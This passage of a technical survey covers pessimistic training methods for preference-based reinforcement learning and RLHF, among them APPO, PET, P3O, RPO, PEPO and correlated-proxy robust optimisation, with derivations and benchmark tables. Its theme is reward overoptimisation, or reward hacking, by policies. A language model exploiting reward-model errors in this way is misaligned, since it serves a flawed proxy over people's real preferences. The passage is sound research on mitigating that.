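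The adversary still needs to know how the policy would score, which normally means running it. APPO avoids this with a change of variables. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from step $h$ onwards if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. The reward for one step is the difference between this value and the expected value at the next step:

$$r_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)-\mathbb E\big[Q_{h+1}(s',a')\big],$$

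where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. Choosing $Q$ therefore determines the reward function. A standard identity also gives

$$J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)=\sum_h\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}Q_h(s,a')-Q_h(s,a)\Big].$$

The states on the right all come from the data, so no one has to run the new policy.

In each round, the adversary trains the network $Q$ to give low values to the policy's actions and high values to the recorded ones, while keeping the reward gaps that $Q$ implies close to the learned ones. The policy update then uses the same network to multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q_h(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the probabilities. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, there is only one step and $Q$ is the reward.

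Kang and Oh deal with instability by keeping the policy's steps small and averaging the policies from all rounds. Their theorem assumes that the adversary solves its problem in every round and that the class of value functions contains the correct $Q$ for every policy and reward function. Halving the permitted loss takes about 4 times as many comparisons, 4 times as many rounds and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. Zhan and colleagues' corresponding algorithm needs only 4 times as many unlabelled trajectories, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently with neural networks.

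### How APPO performed

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using recordings of agents that succeeded about half the time. They used the true reward to generate preference labels for pairs of 25-step segments. They chose datasets on which random or constant rewards don't produce good policies, because some offline algorithms otherwise succeed even with the wrong reward.

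The table gives success rates in per cent with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five runs. The first two columns use implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, with the true reward and the learned reward respectively. APPO uses the same reward model as the second column.

| Task | True reward | Learned reward | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 88.3 | 8.5 | 59.0 |
| Same, with a wall in the way | 56.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 |
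| Close box | 93.4 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Turn dial | 75.4 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 87.5 | 17.4 |
| Sweep into hole | 78.8 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
| Open drawer | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Pull lever | 98.5 | 89.0 | 77.0 |

APPO helped most on the two button tasks, where the ordinary algorithm succeeded with the true reward but failed with the learned one. On the sweeping task, the ordinary algorithm succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time with the learned reward, but APPO failed on most attempts. APPO's success rate there was 26.8 per cent with 500 comparisons and lower with 1,000. Across both dataset sizes, APPO beat the ordinary algorithm in 8 of 16 cases and had a slightly higher average.

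These results don't isolate the effect of pessimism about rewards. On two tasks, APPO did better than implicit Q-learning trained with the true reward, so some of the difference must come from how the two algorithms train a policy.

The tested version also differs from the one in the theorem. To stabilise training, it uses two $Q$ networks, slowly updated copies of them, and a separate network that learns the value of each state from the lower of the two $Q$ estimates. Taking the lower estimate adds further pessimism, separately at each state. The theorem's condition on the weight is also unlikely to hold. The experiments' setting corresponds to $w\approx33$, but a policy that is twice as likely as the data to take the recorded action at each of 25 steps has a trajectory ratio of about 34 million. Kang and Oh found that a wide range of weights worked, though tuning improved performance and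 stability.

### PET: a pessimistic reward model

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), a method for language models, avoids training a policy while the reward is changing. Instead, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses rejection sampling, also called best-of-$n$ sampling, as the policy.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way.
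2. Fine-tune it against rejection sampling. At each step, a fixed base policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the current reward model picks one. A gradient step then lowers the reward of that response, raises the reward of a response from a reference policy, and improves the fit to a batch of comparisons.
3. Freeze the reward model and train a policy to maximise its score, with no KL penalty.

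The second stage is simpler than most adversarial training because only the reward model needs training. The policy picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, which is the best way to choose among them under the current reward, so it adapts as soon as the reward changes. The gradient is also simple because Xu and colleagues can ignore how a small change in the reward would alter which responses rejection sampling picks, by the same reasoning as in Danskin's theorem. Starting from a reward model that already fits the data also helps.

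The fine-tuned model predicted the comparisons about as well as the original. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed rewards that the comparisons leave uncertain, as a pessimistic method should.

Xu and colleagues bound how far rejection sampling with the fine-tuned reward can fall short of any other rejection-sampling policy with the same base policy and the same $n$. The bound is proportional to $(C^2+1)/\sqrt N$, where $C$ is essentially the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues. For poorly covered policies, the number of comparisons needed therefore grows as $C^4$, compared with $C^2$ for the constrained method. A likely reason is that PET fixes the weight on the log-likelihood without knowing $C$.

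The proof also assumes, without justification, that the fine-tuned reward is the worst one for the final policy. Fine-tuning only finds the reward function whose best rejection-sampling policy has the lowest penalised score. The two reward functions can differ when responses have equal scores. In the earlier example with features $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, minimising the higher of the two scores makes them equal, so always giving the first response is optimal for the frozen reward, even though that policy has a worst-case value of −0.74. The assumption holds if rewards are linear and ties never occur.

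Fine-tuning trains the reward model adversarially against the rejection-sampling policy as a whole. Once the reward model is frozen, the penalty acts through each response's fixed score, and the model can't adjust if a new policy exploits a different error.

### Is the KL penalty unnecessary?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy can safely maximise the PET reward without regularisation. The later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF: KL Regularization is Not Necessary*, also reports that PET removes most of the reward model's bias towards long responses.

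The main evidence comes from summarising Reddit posts with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the policies' summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, but training against the PET reward model did not. This is good evidence that PET prevented severe overoptimisation in this experiment, and that a policy can move a long way from the reference and still write good summaries. The gain over ordinary training with a KL penalty was small. The judge preferred the PET policy's summaries to those from ordinary training with the penalty 57.2 per cent of the time. It preferred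 them 50.1 per cent of the time to summaries from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The theorem doesn't cover the policy in the last row. Rejection sampling from $n$ responses can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the KL divergence from that policy is at most $\log n$. This limit is about 4.2 for $n=64$, the value used for fine-tuning, whereas the unpenalised policy reached a divergence of 114 from the reference. The reference and base policies are the same model sampled at different temperatures, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the policy is almost certainly far outside the theorem's range. In effect, the theorem replaces the explicit KL penalty with the limit built into rejection sampling. Xu and colleagues note in an appendix that rejection sampling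 depends on this limit to be cautious.

Policy training also lasted only one pass through the data. Stopping early limits overoptimisation too, so the experiment doesn't show what longer training on the frozen reward would do.

The results for rejection sampling, where the theorem does apply, are harder to interpret. PET raised the win rate from 28.4 to 38.2 per cent with 16 responses per prompt, but only from 34.2 to 36.8 per cent with 128. If PET were mainly preventing overoptimisation, its advantage should grow with more responses, but the advantage shrank as results with the ordinary reward model kept improving. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives separate theoretical support for pessimism in this setting by proving that a cautious rule can beat ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling, though the proof uses a simplified model that is not meant to be realistic.

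On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the PET policy scored 98.3 and the DPO policy 95.0 on the measure used to generate the labels. In a repeat with a different random seed, PET's score fell to about 93.9, while DPO's stayed at 95.0.

The weaker claim that a KL penalty is not enough has better support. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that DPO and two related methods can learn a poor policy even when it stays close to the initial model, because a bad response with few comparisons may look good by chance. But this result doesn't show that developers can leave out the penalty when they use a pessimistic reward.

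### Pessimism without a reward function

All these methods assume that some reward function explains people's choices, but none can if preferences form a cycle. A preference model avoids this assumption by directly estimating $p(y,y')$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. It requires only that $p(y,y')+p(y',y)=1$.

Training then becomes a game between two policies, each trained to write the response people prefer. The game is symmetric, because exchanging the players turns a win rate of $p$ into $1-p$. Both players therefore have the same optimal policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If people always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, this policy gives each response a third of the time. Symmetry simplifies training, since one policy can play against itself. As *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) explains, an even mixture of the policies from this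 self-play approximates the optimal policy.

Pessimism breaks this symmetry. When the data leave $p$ uncertain, the adversary chooses the preference function that is worst for the policy being trained and therefore best for its opponent. Exchanging the players would require a different preference function, so the two players no longer have the same problem, and self-play doesn't solve the game.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious pessimistic version can also behave badly. Suppose people always prefer A to B, and nobody has compared either with a third response, U. Let the policy give U with probability $q$ and A otherwise, and count identical responses as half a win. Against an opponent that always gives A, the worst case is that people always prefer A to U, and the policy's win rate is $(1-q)/2$.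 Against an opponent that always gives U, the worst case is that people always prefer U to A, and the win rate is $q/2$. The lower of the two win rates is highest at $q=1/2$, so the pessimistic policy gives U half the time and has a worst-case win rate of only 25 per cent.

With rewards and well-chosen baseline responses, pessimism makes a policy avoid unfamiliar responses. Here the opponent can use an unfamiliar response, so the policy must guard against the possibility that this response is excellent. Earlier guarantees for this kind of pessimism require data comparing the chosen policy with every possible response, which is unrealistic for text.

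Gupta and colleagues restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover well. In the example, the opponent can then give only A or B, and always giving A wins at least half the time. In general, they allow an opponent only if the plausible preference functions disagree about it by at most $C$ times as much, in mean squared difference, as they do on the data. If $\varepsilon$ bounds their average absolute disagreement on the data, the resulting policy beats any covered policy with probability at least

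$$\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

The error term can be large. If the functions disagree by one percentage point on average and $C=4$, the guaranteed win rate is only 10 per cent.

The practical algorithm, P3O, replaces this objective with an upper bound and alternates gradient steps between a policy and a preference model trained against that policy. Because an upper bound can overstate the worst-case value, the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to P3O. Gupta and colleagues tested P3O and a version with a reward model, PRPO, on summarisation and general assistance, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Both reached higher quality than DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method, and neither got worse with further training. A game-based method without pessimism levelled off at a lower win rate on summarisation. It matched their win rates on general assistance, but its answers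 were much longer and more idiosyncratic.

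## Swapping the order of max and min

In the methods so far, the adversary chooses its reward function after the policy is chosen. If the adversary chooses first, the best policy for that function has a simple formula, and the two-player game becomes a single loss that developers can minimise directly. Liu and colleagues derived this loss in 2024 for a method they called Regularised Preference Optimisation (RPO). The loss is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss plus a term for imitating baseline responses.

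DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues, treats $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ as the reward of a response and fits it to the comparisons. If the policy is flexible enough, the result is the same as fitting a reward model and then maximising the learned reward with a KL penalty.

### From a game to a single loss

RPO starts from the penalised problem of the previous section and adds a KL term:

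$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal G}F(\pi,r),\qquad F(\pi,r)=J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)-\beta K(\pi)-w\,\ell(r),$$

where $K(\pi)$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. Making the adversary move first can only raise the value, because the policy then sees the reward function before it replies:

$$\max_\pi\min_rF(\pi,r)\ \le\ \min_r\max_\pi F(\pi,r).$$

Liu and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal under certain conditions, using a theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. The policy may be any rule that gives only responses the reference policy could give. The reward class must be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded, and nearly convex. Nearly convex means that for any two reward functions in the class and any choice of weights, the class contains a function whose value of $F$ is no higher than the weighted average of their values, whatever the policy. A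 convex class meets this condition because it contains the weighted average of the two functions.

The next step solves the policy's problem for a fixed reward function. The solution, which appeared earlier without its normalising factor $Z_r(x)$, is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},\qquad Z_r(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

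Rearranging the KL divergence gives

$$J(\pi;r)-\beta K(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best reply. This step requires a positive $\beta$ and a policy that can take any form. The adversary now has to minimise

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]-J(\mu;r)-w\,\ell(r).$$

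Nobody can calculate $Z_r(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. DPO's change of variables removes it. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_r$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$

Substituting this for $r$ in $J(\mu;r)$ cancels the first term of the adversary's objective. In the log-likelihood, $Z_r(x)$ cancels because only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Dropping a constant and dividing by $wN$ leaves the RPO loss:

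$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

with $\eta=1/(wN)$. The sum is the DPO loss. The other term trains the policy to imitate the baseline responses, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Searching over policies instead of reward functions adds an assumption: apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward class must consist of the functions $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the policies that the network can represent.

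It remains to check that this best reply is the max-min policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the max-min policy and $\hat r$ the adversary's best first move. If both orders of play have the value $V$, then

$$V=\min_rF(\hat\pi,r)\le F(\hat\pi,\hat r)\le\max_\pi F(\pi,\hat r)=V,$$

so $\hat\pi$ is a best reply to $\hat r$. The KL term makes the best reply unique, which means that $\hat\pi=\pi_{\hat r}$. Under these assumptions, minimising the RPO loss solves the penalised problem exactly. As before the exchange, the pessimism applies to the policy as a whole.

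### Why the KL term matters

The earlier example with features $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ shows what can go wrong without the KL term. The estimated weights are $(1.5,0)$, and the adversary may move them by a distance of up to 1. If the adversary picks $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ first, the policy chooses the better response and gets a reward of $\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. The adversary's best choice is $(0.5,0)$, which limits the reward to 0.5. This equals the max-min value, so swapping the order of max and min does not change the value.

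At those weights, however, every mixture of the two responses scores 0.5, so the reward function alone does not single out the safe even mixture. Adding a KL term with an even reference policy does, for any positive $\beta$, because both responses have the same reward and $\pi_r$ therefore keeps the reference probabilities of one half each.

An uneven reference policy also works, but a small error in the adversary's weights can then change the policy a lot. Suppose the reference policy gives the first response 90 per cent of the time and $\beta=0.01$. The adversary's best weights are then about $(0.5,-0.0055)$, and the best reply gives the first response 50.1 per cent of the time. The tiny second weight is enough to offset the reference policy's bias towards the first response because the formula divides rewards by $\beta$. If training stopped at $(0.5,0)$, the adversary's objective would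 be only 0.005 above its minimum, but the policy would still give the first response 90 per cent of the time and its worst-case value would be −0.39.

### A response nobody compared

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the imitation term with one prompt, three responses and a single comparison, in which a beat b.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | A possible DPO policy | RPO, imitating the winner |
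|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected true reward | | 0.675 | 0.5 | 1 |

The DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero when b has no probability, regardless of how the policy divides the rest between a and c. DPO can therefore produce a policy that outputs c half the time, even though the data contain no comparisons with c, and that performs worse than the reference policy. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example in which the unseen response has a probability of 0.8.

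RPO adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(a)$, which is lowest when $a$ has all the probability. Imitation without DPO would give the same policy, so the example shows how the extra term prevents harm but not that combining it with DPO is better than imitation alone.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline responses come from the reference policy, the loss is lowest when c keeps its probability of 0.1, so the comparison only moves probability from b to a. With a small $\eta$, the final policy gives probabilities near 0.9 for a, 0 for b and 0.1 for c, with an expected true reward of 0.9.

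DPO does not necessarily reach the bad solution. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent from the reference policy would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave that of c unchanged, so c would become less likely. The danger arises in neural networks because the same parameters affect every response. Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the winning responses kept falling during DPO training, so probability was moving to other responses.

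### The guarantee

For rewards between 0 and $R$, Liu and colleagues set $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and choose $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the max-min policy falls short of any other policy $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[c\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+K(\pi)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class and $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues. The coefficient enters as a square, as it did for PET, because $\eta$ does not depend on it. When the exchange is exact, the guarantee also covers the policy that minimises the RPO loss.

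The bound is more informative about the rate than about the actual loss. Raising $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the first term by about 1,600. If the comparison policy has a KL divergence of 100 from the reference policy, the second term alone is still 1 after 10,000 comparisons, as large as the whole range of rewards when $R=1$.

The result extends to new mixes of prompts. If no prompt becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in training, the shortfall from the best policy grows by at most a factor of $k$.

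### When the reward class is not convex

Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex class, so the adversary may do worse by moving first. For example, suppose the class contains only the two reward functions from the earlier example. One gives action A a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 0, and the other reverses these rewards. The reference policy and the baseline both choose A half the time, and the two functions fit the comparisons almost equally well.

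The best policy is the coin toss when the adversary moves second. If the adversary moves first, it has to commit to one reward function, and the policy can reply with the action with the highest reward under that function. The policy does equally well whichever function the adversary chooses, so the adversary picks the one that fits the data slightly better, which is the learned reward. RPO then gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF, with no pessimism. With $\beta=0.1$, this policy chooses one action more than 99.99 per cent of the time and gets almost no reward if the other function is true.

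If the class also contained the average of the two functions, under which each action is worth 1/2, the adversary could choose that instead. The KL term would then make the coin toss the optimal policy.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that more data may not solve the problem. The proof also uses a class of two reward functions, one of them true. A good policy gives each response at most twice as often as the reference policy, which generated the data. Yet if $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log N)$, RPO falls short of that good policy by at least a fixed amount, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. With a larger $\beta$, the shortfall is at least a constant divided by $\log N$. Both bounds hold for every $\eta$.

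With more than about 75 comparisons, the guarantee's setting of $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ falls in the range where the loss is fixed. Even in the other range, the loss shrinks very slowly. At a million comparisons, $1/\log N$ is 0.07, whereas $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.001. The guarantee for the original max-min problem still holds in this case, because the proof does not need convexity until the step that swaps max and min.

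For a language model, convexity is a strong requirement. Averaging the rewards $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\beta\log(\pi_2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ produces the reward of a policy proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\pi_2(y\mid x)}$. A model that generates one token at a time may be able to represent $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ but not this combination, because normalising it requires a sum over all complete responses. Larger networks may come closer to convexity. For example, with separate reward models, a network with twice as many hidden units can compute the average of two smaller networks' outputs.

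Without convexity, the value of the swapped problem is only an upper bound on the max-min value, so the earlier guarantee for lower bounds doesn't apply. The RPO loss still discourages the policy from abandoning the baseline responses, which may be useful, but the amount of protection this gives no longer follows from the max-min argument.

### Tests of the imitation term

Other researchers had already added imitation terms to preference losses, so RPO's main contribution was the theoretical justification. Liu and colleagues used the winning responses as the baseline, which adds almost no computation because DPO already calculates their probabilities.

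They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with $\eta=0.005$. GPT-4 judged all three tests in the table. MT-Bench scores answers to multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of answers preferred to GPT-4's, here adjusted for length.

| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
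| Wins against the reference model (%) | 77.3 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

RPO did better in every row, but mostly by small margins. In direct comparisons on held-out prompts, it beat DPO 56 per cent of the time with Mistral and 54 per cent with Gemma. Each figure comes from 150 judgements, so its standard error is about 4 points. A separate run used a stronger imitation term, averaged over the length of each response. In that run, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45.3 to 49.9 per cent, while the score on basic programming tasks stayed at 54.2.

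RPO also kept the probability of the winning responses higher than DPO did. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence of less overoptimisation, but the imitation term raises that probability directly, whether or not the policy's other responses improve.

In the gradient, the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, each with weight $\beta\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for the two. The imitation term also raises the winner's log-probability, but with a constant weight of $\eta\beta$. With $\eta=0.005$, imitation adds only 1 per cent to the weight on the winner at the start of training and does not match DPO's contribution until $g$ reaches 5.3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that a coefficient large enough to fully correct DPO's faults also makes imitation dominate the update. Developers may therefore have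 to choose between weak protection and a method that mostly copies the winners.

A constant weight does help on comparisons where the reference policy prefers the loser. DPO measures progress relative to the reference policy, so its updates can shrink while the trained policy still prefers the loser. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 20 times as likely as the winner, and training has reduced this to 2.7 times. With $\beta=1$, the DPO weight has already fallen to 12 per cent of its maximum. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found that even a well-trained reference model preferred the loser in about 45 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large comparison dataset. They treat the reference policy as neutral on these pairs, which improved benchmark results over DPO by an average of 41.2 per cent in relative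 terms. Treating it as neutral changes the reward that the trained policy implies, so the derivation of RPO does not cover this method.

Results for the imitation term in other settings are mixed. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested it on models that process images and found that it made training more stable, but its effect depended on the task and it could cause overfitting on simple examples. Imitating the winners first and then running DPO from that model gave the most stable training.

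If a good response has few comparisons and loses them by chance, an imitation term based on winners also reinforces the error. *Sail into the Headwind* gives a problem with three responses in which the best available policy has an expected reward of 0.58. DPO with an imitation term of any weight produces all three responses equally often and has an expected reward of 0.33.

### An ensemble of DPO policies

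A method from February 2026, Pessimistic Ensemble-based Preference Optimisation (PEPO), keeps the simplicity of DPO without exchanging max and min. As *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes, it splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a slightly cautious DPO policy $\pi_i$ on each. The final policy is

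$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \min_{i=1,\dots,L}\ \pi_i(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_i(x)},$$

where $\zeta_i(x)$ centres each member's scores, as described earlier. This is the exact solution to the KL-regularised problem when each response's reward is the lowest that any member implies. The pessimism therefore applies to each response separately, so errors can't cancel across responses, but the step from rewards to the policy does not need a convex reward class.

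Suppose two ensemble members give a, b and c probabilities of $(0.5,0,0.5)$ and $(0.9,0,0.1)$. If we ignore the centring, the minima are $(0.5,0,0.1)$, which rescale to $(0.83,0,0.17)$. The ensemble makes c less likely because the members disagree about it. If both members had given c a probability of 0.5, the final policy would have too, which illustrates the weakness of ensembles discussed earlier.

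Rescaling is impractical for whole responses, so PEPO can instead draw a response from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability the drawing member gives it. In the example, it would accept 60 per cent of draws. PEPO accepts fewer draws as the members disagree more, so the large experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members at each word fragment.

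The guarantee applies only to finite lists of prompts and responses. With $n$ prompts and $m$ possible responses to each, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $nm^2$, which rules out ordinary text. The theorem also requires about $3.5\log(nm^2/\delta)$ members, or 51 for 1,000 prompts with ten responses each and 95 per cent confidence. In the experiments, however, two or three were enough to stop performance from falling during training.

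The PEPO paper compared its method with DPO plus imitation and with Huang and colleagues' χPO, which adds a stronger penalty for making rare responses common. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts on which each policy beat its starting model.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

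The standard errors are at most 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. However, the figures come from each method's best epoch (pass through the data), so they don't show how well a developer would do without knowing when to stop. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then got worse, and its loss on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to the best stopping point.

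The paper attributes PEPO's lead partly to the data, which contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. It argues that the rival methods lose their guarantees when the distribution of responses is unknown. This is a fair objection to χPO, whose theory assumes the reference policy generated the data. It is less convincing for RPO, which needs only samples of baseline responses, and the dataset's winning responses provide those. The lack of convexity is a more serious gap in RPO's guarantee, and it remains even when the reference policy generated every response.

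## Sets defined by correlation or distance from the learned reward

Most of the reward sets described so far are built from annotators' comparisons. Developers without access to the comparisons can assume a limit on how wrong the reward model is, for example that the true reward has at least a certain correlation with the learned one, or lies within a fixed distance of it. The max-min guarantee still holds if the true reward is in the set. But unlike a likelihood set, which contains the true reward with a stated probability, an assumed set has no confidence level unless the developer justifies one separately.

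### Rewards correlated with a proxy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) let the adversary choose any reward function that has a given correlation with a proxy reward, measured over the reference policy's behaviour. The proxy can be a learned reward or a hand-written formula.

Let $\tilde r$ be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over that behaviour. Let $c$ be the assumed correlation, and fix the mean $M$ and standard deviation $V$ of the adversary's function. The adversary can then choose any function of the form

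$$r=M+V\big(c\,\tilde r+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,z\big),$$

where $z$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $\tilde r$.

These conditions are averages over the reference policy's behaviour, but the adversary wants to minimise an average over the new policy's behaviour. A change of measure connects the two. Let $L$ be the new policy's visit frequency for a state and action divided by the reference policy's, which for single answers is $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Then $\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[L\,r]$. Let $m$ be the new policy's expected $\tilde r$. Since $z$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $\tilde r$, subtracting $1+m\tilde r$ from $L$ leaves its average product with $z$ unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

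$$\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[Lz]=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(L-1-m\tilde r)\,z\big]\ \ge\ -\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(L-1-m\tilde r)^2\big]}=-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2},$$

where $\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[(L-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' behaviour. The adversary reaches this bound by making $z$ proportional to $-(L-1-m\tilde r)$. The worst-case value is therefore exactly

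$$M+V\Big[c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}\Big].$$

The reference policy's value is $M$, so the bracketed term is the worst-case advantage over the reference policy, in units of $V$. Neither $M$ nor $V$ affects which policy is best.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their rescaled proxy rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Policy | Expected proxy | $\chi^2$ | Worst case, $c=0.9$ | Worst case, $c=0.4$ |
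|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.00 | 9.0 | 0.83 | −1.25 |
| A 54%, B 46% | 1.54 | 3.0 | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| A 30%, B 40%, C 30% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy is best when the correlation is 0.9, and the third is best when it is 0.4. At 0.9, the adversary's function against the second policy gives A and B the same reward, 1.05, and gives C and D less, so changing the mix would not help.

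The penalty depends on the whole policy because one function $z$ scores all the responses. The third policy incurs no penalty because it changes each response's probability in exact proportion to the proxy, so $L-1-m\tilde r$ is zero everywhere and the adversary has nothing to exploit. If the adversary could choose a different function for each response, the same policy's worst-case value at a correlation of 0.4 would be −1.27 instead of 0.40.

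A developer does not need to know the correlation $c$ exactly. For any policy whose expected proxy reward is at least the reference policy's, the worst-case value rises with $c$, so underestimating $c$ is safe. Held-out comparisons can help to justify an estimate. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.4 means that they rank a random pair of responses the same way 63 per cent of the time, and 0.9 means 86 per cent. But adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes the overall correlation and does not affect the comparisons.

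### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

If the reference policy never takes an action, that action's reward doesn't affect the correlation, the mean or the variance. The adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low, so any policy that takes the action has a worst-case value of minus infinity. The guarantee from Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore covers only policies whose actions the reference policy also takes.

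Language models give almost every response some probability, so the formula rarely excludes a response, but it penalises rare ones heavily. The chi-squared divergence is at least $e^{K}-1$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the proxy is never more than five standard deviations above its mean, a policy can match the reference policy in the worst case only when $\chi^2\le25/(1-c^2)$. This limits the KL divergence to 4.9 when the correlation is 0.9 and to 3.4 when it is 0.4. In the summarisation experiment with PET described earlier, even ordinary training with a KL penalty reached a KL divergence of 9.2.

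### The earlier regulariser

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced this definition of a correlated proxy in 2025. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

$$m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

When divided by $c$, the max-min objective has the stronger coefficient $\sqrt{1-c^2}/c$. But it also subtracts $m^2$ under the square root, so it doesn't penalise movement that the proxy explains.

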